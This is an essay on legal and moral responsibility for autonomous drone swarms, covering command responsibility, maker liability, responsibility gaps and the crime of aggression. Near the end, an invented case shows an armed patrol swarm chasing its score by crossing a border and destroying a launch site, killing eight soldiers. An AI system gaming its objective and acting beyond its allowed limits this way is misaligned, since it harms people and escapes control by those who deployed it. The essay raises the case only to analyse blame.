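A superior can be guilty of a crime without ordering it. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them. Prosecutors must also show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes, and that they resulted from her failure to control her forces properly. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I similarly require commanders to prevent, suppress and report violations.

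"Should have known" is a lower standard than article 30's intent and knowledge, but it applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, which a drone can't do. A general may therefore be guilty if she carelessly ignores signs that her soldiers are shooting prisoners, but may not be if she is just as careless about signs that her drones are hitting ambulances.

Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, reviews proposals to extend command responsibility to the weapons themselves and finds them impracticable. Treating a drone as a soldier makes little sense, since nobody can punish or court-martial it. But ordinary command responsibility still applies if the human operator committed a crime. In Zaporizhzhia, if the operators knowingly attacked a civilian station, their superiors could be liable for failing to stop them. ACLED had already described a pattern of such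 attacks growing since April, so a superior would find it hard to claim ignorance. If the superiors gave the orders, prosecutors could instead charge them with ordering the attacks and wouldn't need article 28.

### The maker

The ICC can try only people, so it can't prosecute a drone company. It could try an engineer who helped commit a war crime, but its statute generally requires that the engineer acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Boulanin and colleagues consider it unrealistic to prove that a designer, working long before anyone launched the weapon, intended indiscriminate attacks. They think recklessness or negligence would be a more plausible basis for liability, if the law allowed it.

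The drone in Zaporizhzhia had several makers. Public accounts don't name the people who built its airframe or wrote its recognition software. Nvidia, the best-known maker, supplied the small computer it carried. Nvidia is also the least promising defendant, because selling a general-purpose robot computer that someone later puts in a bomb is very different from writing software to find propane tanks. Nvidia doesn't sell the computer in Russia, though buyers there can get it through resale, according to Ruberry.

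Civil law doesn't require criminal intent, and product liability often requires no fault if a defective product injures someone. But product liability is poorly suited to weapons. The crash into the building might count as a defect, but if the drone had hit the propane tank as intended, the victims' families would have had no defect to sue over.

Governments also tend to protect the companies that arm them. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The victims' families sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's air-defence system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, reasoning that the law doesn't let people sue over combat decisions of this kind. People rather than a machine had chosen the target, but anyone suing an American drone maker over a wartime strike would probably face the same obstacle.

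### Why a swarm makes proof harder

A swarm can spread the decision to attack among several drones and the people who designed and launched them. Oktenli, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that the evidence investigators need depends on how the drones combine their judgments. If every drone must confirm the target, investigators can look for each confirmation. If the operation relies on enough drones getting through, investigators cannot tell from any single drone's record whether the attack was lawful. If one drone leads, investigators need to know whether the person who set its parameters understood what the others would do.

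Suppose a scout drone wrongly labels a bus as a fuel tanker, a second drone passes the label on, and a third attacks. The third drone's record may show no error, since it attacked the target the others reported. To reconstruct the mistake, investigators would need the memories of all three drones. If each memory has a one-in-three chance of being recovered, independently of the others, they will recover all three in one attack out of 27 on average.

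The drones over Zaporizhzhia weren't transmitting, so this difficulty may not arise there. Investigators seem to find it easier to identify which drone killed the victims than to find out who sent it.

### Reviewing, recording and checking

Oktenli thinks the existing law is adequate but armies apply it too late. Oktenli's first proposed remedy is to include the swarm's rule for combining decisions in the article 36 review. Before the drones fly, reviewers should be able to identify where a person exercises judgment in each mode of operation.

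This is a good idea because it doesn't depend on recovering wreckage and gives a court something to compare with what happened. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and engineers may retrain the software after the review. Reviewers would therefore need to repeat the review after major updates and limit the target values an operator can change just before launch. Boulanin and colleagues also warn that reviewers and commanders' legal advisers may each assume the other is responsible for spotting a problem.

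Oktenli also wants records that nobody can secretly alter. They should show when the sensors gave conflicting readings, the software's confidence level, the basis for its decision, and whether its assessment changed before the attack. Such records could show that a commander kept launching the drones even though they had repeatedly flagged doubtful targets.

An attack drone usually destroys its own memory, and jamming may stop it from sending a copy home. The army that launched it also controls whatever records survive and has little reason to publish them. Ukrainian experts could read the code from the Zaporizhzhia strike because it was unencrypted, but an army that took record-keeping seriously would probably encrypt its records so that the enemy couldn't learn how its drones work. A digital signature showing that nobody had changed the code since launch would still help a judge who had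 to rely on evidence from one side.

Even a perfect record shows only what the drone's sensors reported. Oktenli gives the example of an enemy who gradually feeds a swarm false information over weeks, so its records are orderly but wrong. Armies should therefore check the data their drones receive. The checks work best with independent sources, such as satellite images alongside the drones' own cameras, because drones running the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Such checks would help a court distinguish a commander whom the enemy deceived from one who never verified the data, but they can't show what the commander intended.

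### Compensation without a crime

Victims may need compensation even when prosecutors can't prove anyone's guilt. *War Torts* (2016), by the law professor Rebecca Crootof, proposes that states pay for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted with criminal intent. A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim compensation.

A state can already be held responsible without proof of a crime, so the proposal matters most where a state claims that it took reasonable care and the weapon malfunctioned. Under strict liability, taking care is no defence. Boulanin and colleagues describe an argument for applying strict liability to autonomous weapons because they are inherently unpredictable, and because a state that had to pay for every accident would have reason to keep them in controlled surroundings.

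States have already accepted strict liability for objects they launch into space. A 1972 treaty requires the launching state to pay for damage these objects cause on the ground, even if no one was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. But satellites rarely fall on anyone, and the two countries weren't at war. Governments that expect to use thousands of autonomous drones have much more to lose from such a rule, and a state in the middle of a war is unlikely to pay its enemy voluntarily.

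Under strict liability, Russia's liability in the Zaporizhzhia case wouldn't depend on whether it could have foreseen the crash. It would still depend on whether the gas station was a lawful target, unless the rule also covered harm from lawful attacks.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable as well and criticises the expert report before the November conference in Geneva for assigning them no responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether whoever deploys AI agents, including a swarm of them, should be strictly liable. It warns that strict liability would discourage use if nobody could trace or insure the risk. That is a serious objection for a business assistant, but a weaker one for a weapon that nobody can trace or predict, because discouraging the use of such a weapon is a large part of the reason for strict liability.

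Blycha and colleagues also note that ordinary negligence law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. A company couldn't excuse a drone's attack on a bus merely because it hadn't predicted which bus. The European Union's new product liability directive goes further by requiring courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, so no court has used it yet.

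### Whether any court has tried such a case

No court is publicly known to have tried anyone for a strike in which a weapon's software chose the target. Ukrainian prosecutors regularly investigate drone attacks as war crimes. The Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine announced one such investigation after drones hit a supermarket in Zaporizhzhia in September 2025. Prosecutors opened another after a strike on a gas station in the Kherson region killed a woman and injured five other people on 5 June 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Russian drone strikes gas station in Kherson region* (2026). They have probably opened one for the July strike too, though no public report confirms it.

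The suspects would presumably be in Russia or in territory it occupies. Ukrainian law allows trials in the defendant's absence, but prosecutors would still have to identify whoever programmed the drone's route, and they may not be able to do that from the wreckage.

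## Whether autonomous weapons leave no one to blame

A criminal court needs proof of a particular state of mind, so it may acquit an officer who still deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that nobody deserves blame for certain killings by machines. They call this a responsibility gap, where a machine's choice causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, adds the condition that a person who did the same thing would have been responsible. A flood also leaves nobody to blame, but it doesn't create a responsibility gap because it isn't something a person might have done instead. The deaths near the gas station in Zaporizhzhia are a poor example of a gap, because people chose to send an explosive there and can be asked why.

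### Machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual, written or implied, from which the user learns what the machine will do, and this passes control from the maker to the user. If you use a candle properly and still burn down your house, you are responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

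Software that keeps learning while people use it upsets this arrangement, because no manual can describe what it will later do. Matthias imagines a later version of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold, which discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. The makers didn't program the gallop, and the parents may have had no reason to expect it. Such software learns by trial and error, so some mistakes come from the method itself and not from a programmer's error. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and has to change its morals and laws to deal with them.

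But the makers did choose to sell a dog that would experiment with its gait in homes with children. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that an elevator company might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without proper warnings, though not for a particular failure. He also dismisses failure statistics because they don't guarantee what a machine will do next, but responsibility rarely depends on such a guarantee. As with the swarm on the busy city road, a known error rate can be enough to make a commander responsible for the harm, even if nobody could have predicted which truck the drones would hit.

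His argument also only partly fits today's weapons. As far as is publicly known, no attack drone keeps learning in flight, so makers can test the finished software before launch. They may still be unable to explain why a drone classified one object as a tanker and not another.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar idea to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It doesn't mistake them for anything else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it bombs them to frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument about who is responsible has four premises:

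1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can normally answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. Neither can the commander who sends it.
4. Neither can the machine.

It follows that armies may not use such weapons.

He defends the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. Killing people when nobody is answerable for it treats them "like vermin", he argues, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody answerable. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

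On the second premise, Sparrow points out that programmers may have warned the army about a known fault, in which case the army takes on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The third premise is harder to defend, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon differs from an inaccurate gun because it chooses its own targets, and that the more it controls that choice, the less fair it is to blame an officer for it.

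As for the machine, he thinks responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires suffering. If a machine could suffer in a way that made people pity it, it would count as a person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in place of a soldier.

Sparrow concedes that the weapons of 2007 were still similar enough to artillery for their commanders to be responsible. The same is probably true of a Molniya that looks for propane tanks. Even if his argument is sound, it applies only to weapons more autonomous than any drone now known to be in use.

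### Does the machine really decide?

Robillard (2017) argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that Sparrow's last three premises can't all be true. If the weapon is a moral agent, it deserves the blame, and people should also worry about whether it has rights. If it isn't, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they should have foreseen the harm and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally no different from any other equipment failure.

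Sparrow anticipated this objection. He holds that something can be too independent for others to answer for it but not developed enough to answer for itself. Children are like this, so Robillard's choice between two options is too simple. But Robillard is right about every known drone, because each gets its goal from people and can't reject it, whereas children have wishes of their own.

The comparison with parents is also weaker than it looks. Parents stop being responsible for their children largely because the children grow up and become responsible for themselves. Sparrow doesn't give an equally good reason for a programmer to stop being responsible for a weapon that can't be responsible for itself.

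A commenter on Robillard's post suggested that even if somebody is always to blame in principle, so many programmers, officers and politicians may be involved that nobody can work out who it is in practice.

### What a commander controls

Himmelreich disputes the third premise by asking what a commander has to control. On his definition, she controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would happen in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none if she didn't.

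Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone then loses contact. She controls whether people in that region face the risk of being bombed, even though she doesn't control whether the drone bombs a particular column of soldiers. In a similar situation, it might have bombed another column or nothing. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

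The killer wants somebody dead, while the commander may have wanted the drone to spare anyone who surrendered. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is risky. The climber and one of the rangers die. The leader has to explain why she took the risk, but she deserves blame only if she was reckless or negligent.

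This is a good reply to the claim that the commander has no relevant control, but it shows only that she is answerable for launching the drone. Controlling whether "some target or no target" is bombed amounts to controlling whether the drone takes off. How much blame she deserves depends on what she knew about the drone and the place she sent it.

Others place the blame on the decision to launch. Himmelreich mentions philosophers who trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as we do when we blame a drunk driver for a crash he was too drunk to prevent. Nathan Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems to which the user hands over decisions. Wood thinks a weapon can extend its user's will even when nobody can intervene. Drones that an officer sends to burn fuel tankers on one road seem to fit that description better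 than drones told to do whatever helps.

Sparrow can answer the view that launching is the blameworthy act in two ways. The first is that it is unfair to punish an officer for a massacre she neither ordered nor could have stopped. That is true if she is punished as though she had ordered it, but she can still be blamed for a reckless launch, just as we blame drunk drivers for recklessness without treating them as murderers.

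His other answer is better. If a weapon's unpredictability makes it wrong to launch, then armies may not use it, which is what he set out to show. His critics have found someone to blame, but they have also accepted his conclusion for weapons that unpredictable.

### Deaths that are nobody's fault

The remaining weapons are predictable enough that a careful officer may launch them, but they sometimes kill the wrong people anyway. Simpson and Müller (2016) accept in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that nobody may be to blame for some of these deaths, but they deny that this makes the weapons impermissible.

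Simpson and Müller compare the weapons to bridges. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If a once-in-300-years flood brings it down, there may be nobody to blame, because making it strong enough would have taken money from better uses. They call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level". For some products, such as malaria drugs, a single bad reaction doesn't show whether the product meets that level, so someone has to count the reactions across many patients.

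One strike on a civilian car wouldn't show whether targeting software was good enough. One illustration is a robot that attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants. On this view, engineers would be to blame if they built it below the required standard, commanders if they used it outside its limits, and officials if they failed to regulate it. If all of them did their jobs, nobody would be to blame for the remaining deaths.

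The obvious objection is that civilians never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller don't think reducing total deaths is enough, and they explain why with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would cut deaths to 11 by almost removing the risk for 19 million people but making it five times greater for the other million. That looks wrong, because it sacrifices the million for everyone else. Another policy would remove the risk for ten million people and halve it for the rest, so about ten would die and nobody would be in more danger than before.

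They think autonomous weapons can resemble the second policy by taking the attacker's soldiers out of danger while also lowering the risk to civilians. They therefore require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows.

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) answers that being better than human soldiers is the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. This is true but doesn't settle the question, because Simpson and Müller defend deaths that occur even when everyone has taken proper care.

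Sparrow also objects to the argument that civilians might prefer robots. He calls such consent coerced, comparing their choice to being told to accept the risk from the robots or face the army's soldiers instead. That seems to me a stronger objection to the war than to the weapon. If the attackers have no right to be there, they wrong the civilians whether they send robots or soldiers.

The comparison with an all-human army can also mislead if it counts only deaths per attack. Suppose an attack by soldiers kills six civilians on average, and the same attack by drones kills four. If the army attacks twice as often because it no longer risks its own people, the drones will kill eight civilians for every six the soldiers would have killed. To be of much use, the first condition has to cover the whole campaign. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make wars more likely, but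 they treat this as a separate objection.

### Child soldiers

Sparrow's best example of something between a tool and a responsible person is the child soldier. When children fight, he writes, "no one is in control." A child can make plans and choose whom to shoot, so the adults who send him don't fully control him. But he doesn't fully understand what killing means, so it would be wrong to punish him as an adult.

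Simpson and Müller reply with the example of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and forced them to fight. They think Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They also argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous job to someone who isn't competent to do it, as when an adult lets a learner driver take the car out alone.

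Simpson and Müller accept that children's actions can sometimes leave a gap in responsibility. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in England murdered the toddler James Bulger. Simpson and Müller say nobody was fully responsible if the boys' parents couldn't have foreseen it. That case is different because nobody armed the boys and sent them out to kill.

Kony is an easy case, because he wanted the atrocities. It is harder to judge an officer who gives a disciplined sixteen-year-old boy a rifle and strict orders to spare prisoners, and later learns that the boy shot one. She is to blame for sending him, and perhaps he is partly to blame for the shooting, so there may be some blame that neither of them fully deserves. Sparrow is right that this can happen with children, but it is much less clear that it can happen with a drone, which can't deserve a share of the blame and has no wishes that might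 have led it to disobey.

### When only the group goes wrong

A swarm raises a difficulty that Sparrow's single aircraft doesn't, because harm may come from how the drones combine their judgments. Suppose three drones are allowed to attack a vehicle only if it is a fuel tanker and the road around it is clear of civilians. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Is it a tanker? | Is the road clear? | Would it attack on its own? |
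|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Drone 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The swarm attacks because a majority answered yes to each question, even though two of the three drones would have held fire. If drone 2 was right about the road, the attack kills civilians. They would have survived if the same drones, with the same readings, had voted directly on whether to attack.

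There is no responsibility gap here, because the engineers chose the voting rule and could have worked out this pattern by hand before anyone launched the swarm.

Learned behaviour makes it harder to find someone to blame. Suppose training has taught each drone to chase a tanker away from houses before striking it. One night six drones chase six tankers onto the same field, where families who fled the village are sheltering. No drone did anything unusual, and nobody wrote a rule that would send the tankers there. If the engineers had tested the drones only one at a time, they were negligent. But there may be nobody to blame if they had run thousands of simulations with six drones and never seen this happen, and the commander had good reason to think the field was empty.

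This is about as close as a swarm comes to the gap that Matthias described, but it doesn't support Sparrow's first premise, which concerns weapons that typically leave nobody answerable. If surprises like this were common, proper testing would reveal them, and anyone who launched the swarm anyway would be reckless. Launching it without proper testing would also be reckless. So the deaths that are nobody's fault have to be rare enough to escape careful testing.

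### Could a swarm be blamed as a company is?

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use votes like the one in the table to argue that a group can reach a judgment that most of its members reject. They conclude that some groups are agents in their own right. In their view, a group can also be responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

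One of List and Pettit's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Belgium in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts convicted no individual. List and Pettit think it makes sense to hold the company itself responsible in such cases, because otherwise much of the blame will fall on no one.

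An armed swarm faces choices that matter morally, and its voting rule may give it a kind of control over them. But it fails the second condition because it can't judge right and wrong. A company can, because its employees can read an accident report, argue about it and change how the company operates. Voting doesn't give three drones an understanding of why a civilian's death is bad if none of them already has it.

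Robillard suggests judging an autonomous weapon as we would an institution. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures runs in software or in an office full of workers. I think it does, because any of the workers might refuse to follow them.

Group responsibility is a more useful idea for the army that launches the swarm. Suppose the testers skipped one combination of drones, the buyers accepted a vague report, and the commander relied on both. Each mistake might be small and excusable, as some of those on the ferry were. The army as a whole could still be seriously to blame, and unlike the swarm it could apologise, compensate the families and change its procedures. List and Pettit think the individuals would still be responsible for their own part.

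### People who want someone to punish

Even if philosophers agreed on who deserves blame, the public might blame someone else. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". When someone causes serious harm, people want to see that person punished. If a robot causes the harm and no person deserves punishment, that desire has no proper target. Danaher feared that people would then punish scapegoats, or that manufacturers would encourage them to blame the robot. He also thought that people might lose trust in the law if their desire for punishment went unsatisfied too often.

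Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a version of Sparrow's story. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany) after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or weren't native speakers. Everyone read that a general had sent an aircraft to attack a factory and that its pilot bombed surrendering soldiers instead. Some read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the others that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were on a scale from 1 to 7.

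Participants blamed the human pilot more than the AI, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the United States, 0.8 in Japan and 1.2 in Germany. But they also blamed the AI. Its average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. Sparrow had written that people usually balk at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, but these participants mostly didn't balk at it.

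They also blamed the general more for sending the AI than for sending the human, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in each country. But the general who sent the AI got less blame than the human pilot who dropped the bombs. The total blame for pilot and general was about the same in both versions, as if people had a fixed amount to assign and gave some of it to the machine.

The description of the AI may have encouraged this. Someone told that a system can make its own decisions fully might reasonably blame it, but might not blame a real drone with a camera and a small computer. Kneer and Christen always asked about the pilot before the general, which could also have affected the answers. They asked separately who caused the deaths, so participants probably weren't simply confusing cause with blame. In one other study they cite, people judged AI programs less harshly than humans for the same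 wrongs, but in several others people blamed machines as much or more.

Sharing blame with a machine can be convenient for the people in charge. Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors avoided more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. Filler (2026) warns in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that commanders may use such systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgment.

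Blame can also fall too heavily on a junior person. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, which is mainly about drone swarms in disaster relief, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. Longo calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An operator with three seconds to approve each strike would be easy to blame for a bad one, even if the worse decision was to give her twenty drones to supervise.

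## Who is responsible for the goals a swarm serves

A strike can kill only lawful targets and still be part of a war that nobody should have started. Suppose the army invading Selin sends twelve drones against the port's defenders. The drones destroy nine military trucks and kill the soldiers driving them, but harm no civilians. The invader's officers have committed no war crime, but the drivers died because the invader wanted a port it had no right to take, and someone should answer for that.

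Lawyers and philosophers therefore judge how an army fights separately from what it fights for. They call the rules on conduct *jus in bello* and the rules on going to war *jus ad bellum*. Selin's defenders could have a just cause and still commit a war crime by bombing a hospital. Better recognition software and stricter limits on area and time would improve the invader's conduct, but its cause would be just as bad.

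### A crime only leaders can commit

The main criminal charge for starting an unlawful war is the crime of aggression. Under article 8 bis of the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute, a person commits it if:

- they can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action;
- they plan, prepare, start or carry out that state's use of armed force against another state; and
- the use of force is a manifest violation of the United Nations Charter by its character, gravity and scale.

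The article's examples include invasion, blockade and "the use of any weapons" against another state's territory. A government could therefore commit aggression with drones alone.

The first condition excludes almost everyone in an army. The American Branch of the International Law Association (2011) calls aggression solely a "leadership crime" that would never apply to ordinary soldiers. Even an operator who controls a hundred drones doesn't direct the state's military action.

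Arms suppliers would probably escape the charge as well. The judges at Nuremberg acquitted Albert Speer, who had run Germany's arms production, of planning and waging aggressive war, though they convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The head of a drone company would have at least as good a defence, unless he was in effect running the country's defence policy.

Several people can direct a state's action at once, so a president can't escape responsibility by pointing to a powerful general. Prosecutors must prove that the leader knew the facts that made the attack unlawful (for example, that Selin belonged to another country), but not that the leader considered whether it was legal.

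The crime also requires an act by a state. A militia leader who attacks a country with his own drones can't be guilty of it, though a national court could try him for murder. If a government sent the militia and the attack was serious enough, the government's leaders could be guilty.

### Why the ICC can't try Russia's leaders for the invasion

The ICC can try war crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the attacker's nationality. Its power over aggression is much narrower. Members can opt out, and the court can't try aggression committed by a non-member's nationals or on a non-member's territory. Russia isn't a member, so the court still can't try Russians for aggression against Ukraine, even though Ukraine joined in January 2025. The United States and China aren't members either. The UN Security Council can refer a case despite these limits, but Russia, the United States and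 China can each veto a referral.

*Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) explains that the International Criminal Court's (ICC) warrant for President Putin concerns the deportation of Ukrainian children, not the decision to invade. The ICC could try a Russian operator for attacking a civilian gas station in Zaporizhzhia, but it could not try Russia's leaders for starting the war. Killing enemy soldiers is generally lawful in war, so aggression is often the only international crime that covers the deaths of a country's defenders.

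### The special tribunal for Ukraine

Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, agreed in June 2025 to create a special tribunal to fill this gap. It would be the first international court to try the crime of aggression since the Second World War, according to *A Significant Precedent* (Schophaus, 2026).

The tribunal isn't working yet. According to the Council of Europe, 36 countries and the European Union backed a further agreement in May 2026, on the committee that will fund and manage the tribunal. On 25 November, Ukraine's parliament approved joining the committee, and President Zelensky signed the law three days later. But the tribunal needs at least six more ratifications, Ukraine's foreign minister said on 27 November, according to *До запуску Спецтрибуналу за агресію рф бракує 6 ратифікацій* (2026), a report from the Ukrainian news agency УНН. He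 hopes to have them in 2027.

The tribunal also cannot start work until it has enough cash to set up and run for a year, plus pledges for two more years. This condition is in its founding agreement, which the Council of Europe has published with the tribunal's statute.

The statute copies the ICC's definition of aggression, including the rule that only leaders can commit it. It removes functional immunity, which normally protects officials from foreign courts for what they did as part of their job. An amnesty, such as one in a peace deal, would not prevent a prosecution either.

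But the judges can't confirm an indictment against a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister until that person leaves office or their state waives their immunity. Opinio Juris' *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities* (2026) links this limit to the tribunal's power, which comes from Ukraine's own right to try crimes on its territory. Serving leaders have immunity from the courts of other countries.

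The prosecutor can still investigate Putin, the person with the most power to end the war, and publish the charges. The tribunal can try people in their absence only after a judge has confirmed the indictment, so it can't try Putin that way while he is president. It could try others who helped to direct the war, such as a defence minister or a chief of the general staff, much sooner. Anyone it convicted in their absence would have the right to a new trial in person.

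Ukraine's courts have convicted several Russians and Ukrainians of aggression. *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression* (Zubova, 2026) reports that the courts have since refined the scope of the crime to comply with international law.

### Are soldiers to blame for an unjust war?

The law spares ordinary soldiers, but they may still be doing something morally wrong. The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers do no wrong as long as they fight by the rules. In his view, soldiers on both sides have "an equal right to kill" one another, because each is a danger to the other. Their leaders decide whether to go to war and answer for that decision. Many soldiers are conscripts, and many others trust their government when it says the war is just.

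Jeff McMahan, another American philosopher, rejects this equality. *Killing in war and the moral equality thesis* summarises his objection as the claim that killing for immoral purposes can't be justified. A bank robber who shoots a guard can't plead self-defence, even if the guard drew a gun first, because the guard was entitled to draw it. An invading soldier who kills a defender is in much the same position. He may have been deceived, or afraid that his officers would shoot him if he refused. McMahan treats these as excuses, which can reduce or even remove the soldier's blame but don't give him a right to kill.

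The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two camps traditionalists and revisionists. Some positions fall between them. Barry and Christie, in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, hold that soldiers on the two sides are sometimes, but not always, moral equals. Wertheimer, in *Reconnoitering Combatant Moral Equality*, denies that aggressors have any right to kill, but would presume that their soldiers are blameless.

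Walzer's view has a practical advantage. Nearly every army believes its cause is just, so if the law let only the just side kill, both sides would claim the permission and neither would have much reason to spare prisoners. McMahan accepts that the law should for now apply the same rules to both sides. But a legal rule can be useful without capturing the whole moral truth, and Walzer's argument from mutual danger doesn't overcome the bank robber objection. His theory depends mostly on the excuses, which apply much better to some people than to others.

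### An operator, an engineer, an investor and a voter

Walzer and McMahan both blame the leaders who start an unjust war. They disagree more about how much to blame the people who help, and drones change who those people are.

**The remote operator** serves in the invading army and directs a swarm from a bunker far behind the front. Walzer's view implies that she does nothing wrong by attacking the defenders' trucks, while McMahan's implies that she does wrong each time. Her excuses are weaker than those of a frightened conscript in a trench, because she has time to think and can probably read foreign news. If she directs a hundred drones, she may contribute more to the invasion than a company of infantry. Replacing soldiers with drones may therefore leave fewer people to share the blame for fighting, so that each bears more of it.

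**The engineer** writes software that recognises fuel tankers and would work equally well for either army. Walzer thinks armies may attack arms workers in their factories, because those workers supply what soldiers need to fight, but that doesn't make the workers responsible for the war. On McMahan's view, writing the same code can be innocent or wrong, depending on whom she writes it for and what she can foresee. If she wrote it to defend her country and her government later invaded a neighbour, she wouldn't be to blame for writing it, but she would be to blame for improving it after the invasion began. She could probably resign more easily than a soldier could desert.

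**The investor** may be more closely connected to the war than the operator, or hardly connected to it. Someone who funds a startup to arm the invader makes the attack possible and, unlike a conscript, chose to take part. Someone whose pension fund buys a few existing shares in the same company gives it no new money and may not know that the fund owns them. McMahan's approach can explain this difference, which Walzer's rule about soldiers doesn't address.

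**The voter** has the smallest share of responsibility, unless the election was about the war. A person who voted for a party that promised to seize Selin chose that goal, unlike someone who voted for a party that promised lower taxes and then invaded. Even so, one vote among millions probably changed nothing. Walzer thinks people in a democracy bear more responsibility the more freely they could have acted. McMahan also thinks voters can deserve some blame, but that they usually contribute too little to justify killing them.

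*The ethics of war* (Frowe, 2021) reports significant disagreement about how far civilians are liable to attack. Whether someone is to blame is a separate question from whether they are a legitimate target, and the law protects voters equally whether they supported or opposed an invasion.

### Does autonomy take responsibility away from leaders?

If machines make more of the decisions in a war, leaders might seem to be less responsible for it. Three invented cases test this.

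In the first, a president orders her army to take Selin, and a swarm then selects every target by itself.

In the second, a president asks his general staff how to secure access to the sea. The staff enters the question into planning software, which ranks seizing Selin above paying to use its port. The chief of staff recommends the seizure, and the president signs the order.

In the third, a government at peace uses an armed swarm to keep a neighbour's spy drones out of its airspace. The swarm's objective function deducts a point for every spy drone that gets in. If the swarm stays on its own side of the border, five drones get in each night, and it loses 50 points over ten nights. If it destroys the launch site across the border at the end of the first night, it loses only five points. The swarm crosses the border and destroys the site, killing eight soldiers.

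| Person | What they chose | What they knew | What they could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| President who orders the invasion | To take Selin | That it belonged to another country | The whole war, before or after it began |
| Officer who launches the invader's swarm | The road, the hour and the kind of target | That she was fighting on foreign soil | Her own unit's attacks |
| Chief of staff who adopts the software's plan | To recommend a seizure | That the software had also offered a peaceful option | The plan, before it reached the president |
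| President who signs the plan | To seize Selin | Whatever the staff told him, and that Selin was foreign | The whole war |
| Engineer of the border patrol | The score, with no fixed rule against crossing the border | That the software looks for new ways to raise its score | The flaw, before delivery |
| Defence minister who approves the patrol | To keep spy drones out | Nothing about the raid until the next morning | Every flight after the first |

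A president who orders an invasion using a drone swarm is as responsible for it as if soldiers had aimed every gun, because the swarm chooses only how to carry out her war. If the swarm attacked a bus by mistake, she would still be responsible for starting the war, and others might share responsibility for that attack.

In the second case, the software did more, since it proposed the war. The president is still responsible, just as a leader who accepts a human adviser's proposal is, and he could have paid the port fees instead. The chief of staff is responsible too, and a court could well find that he helped direct the state's military action. The analyst who typed in the question isn't guilty of aggression, though he deserves blame if he knew the software was unreliable and didn't say so.

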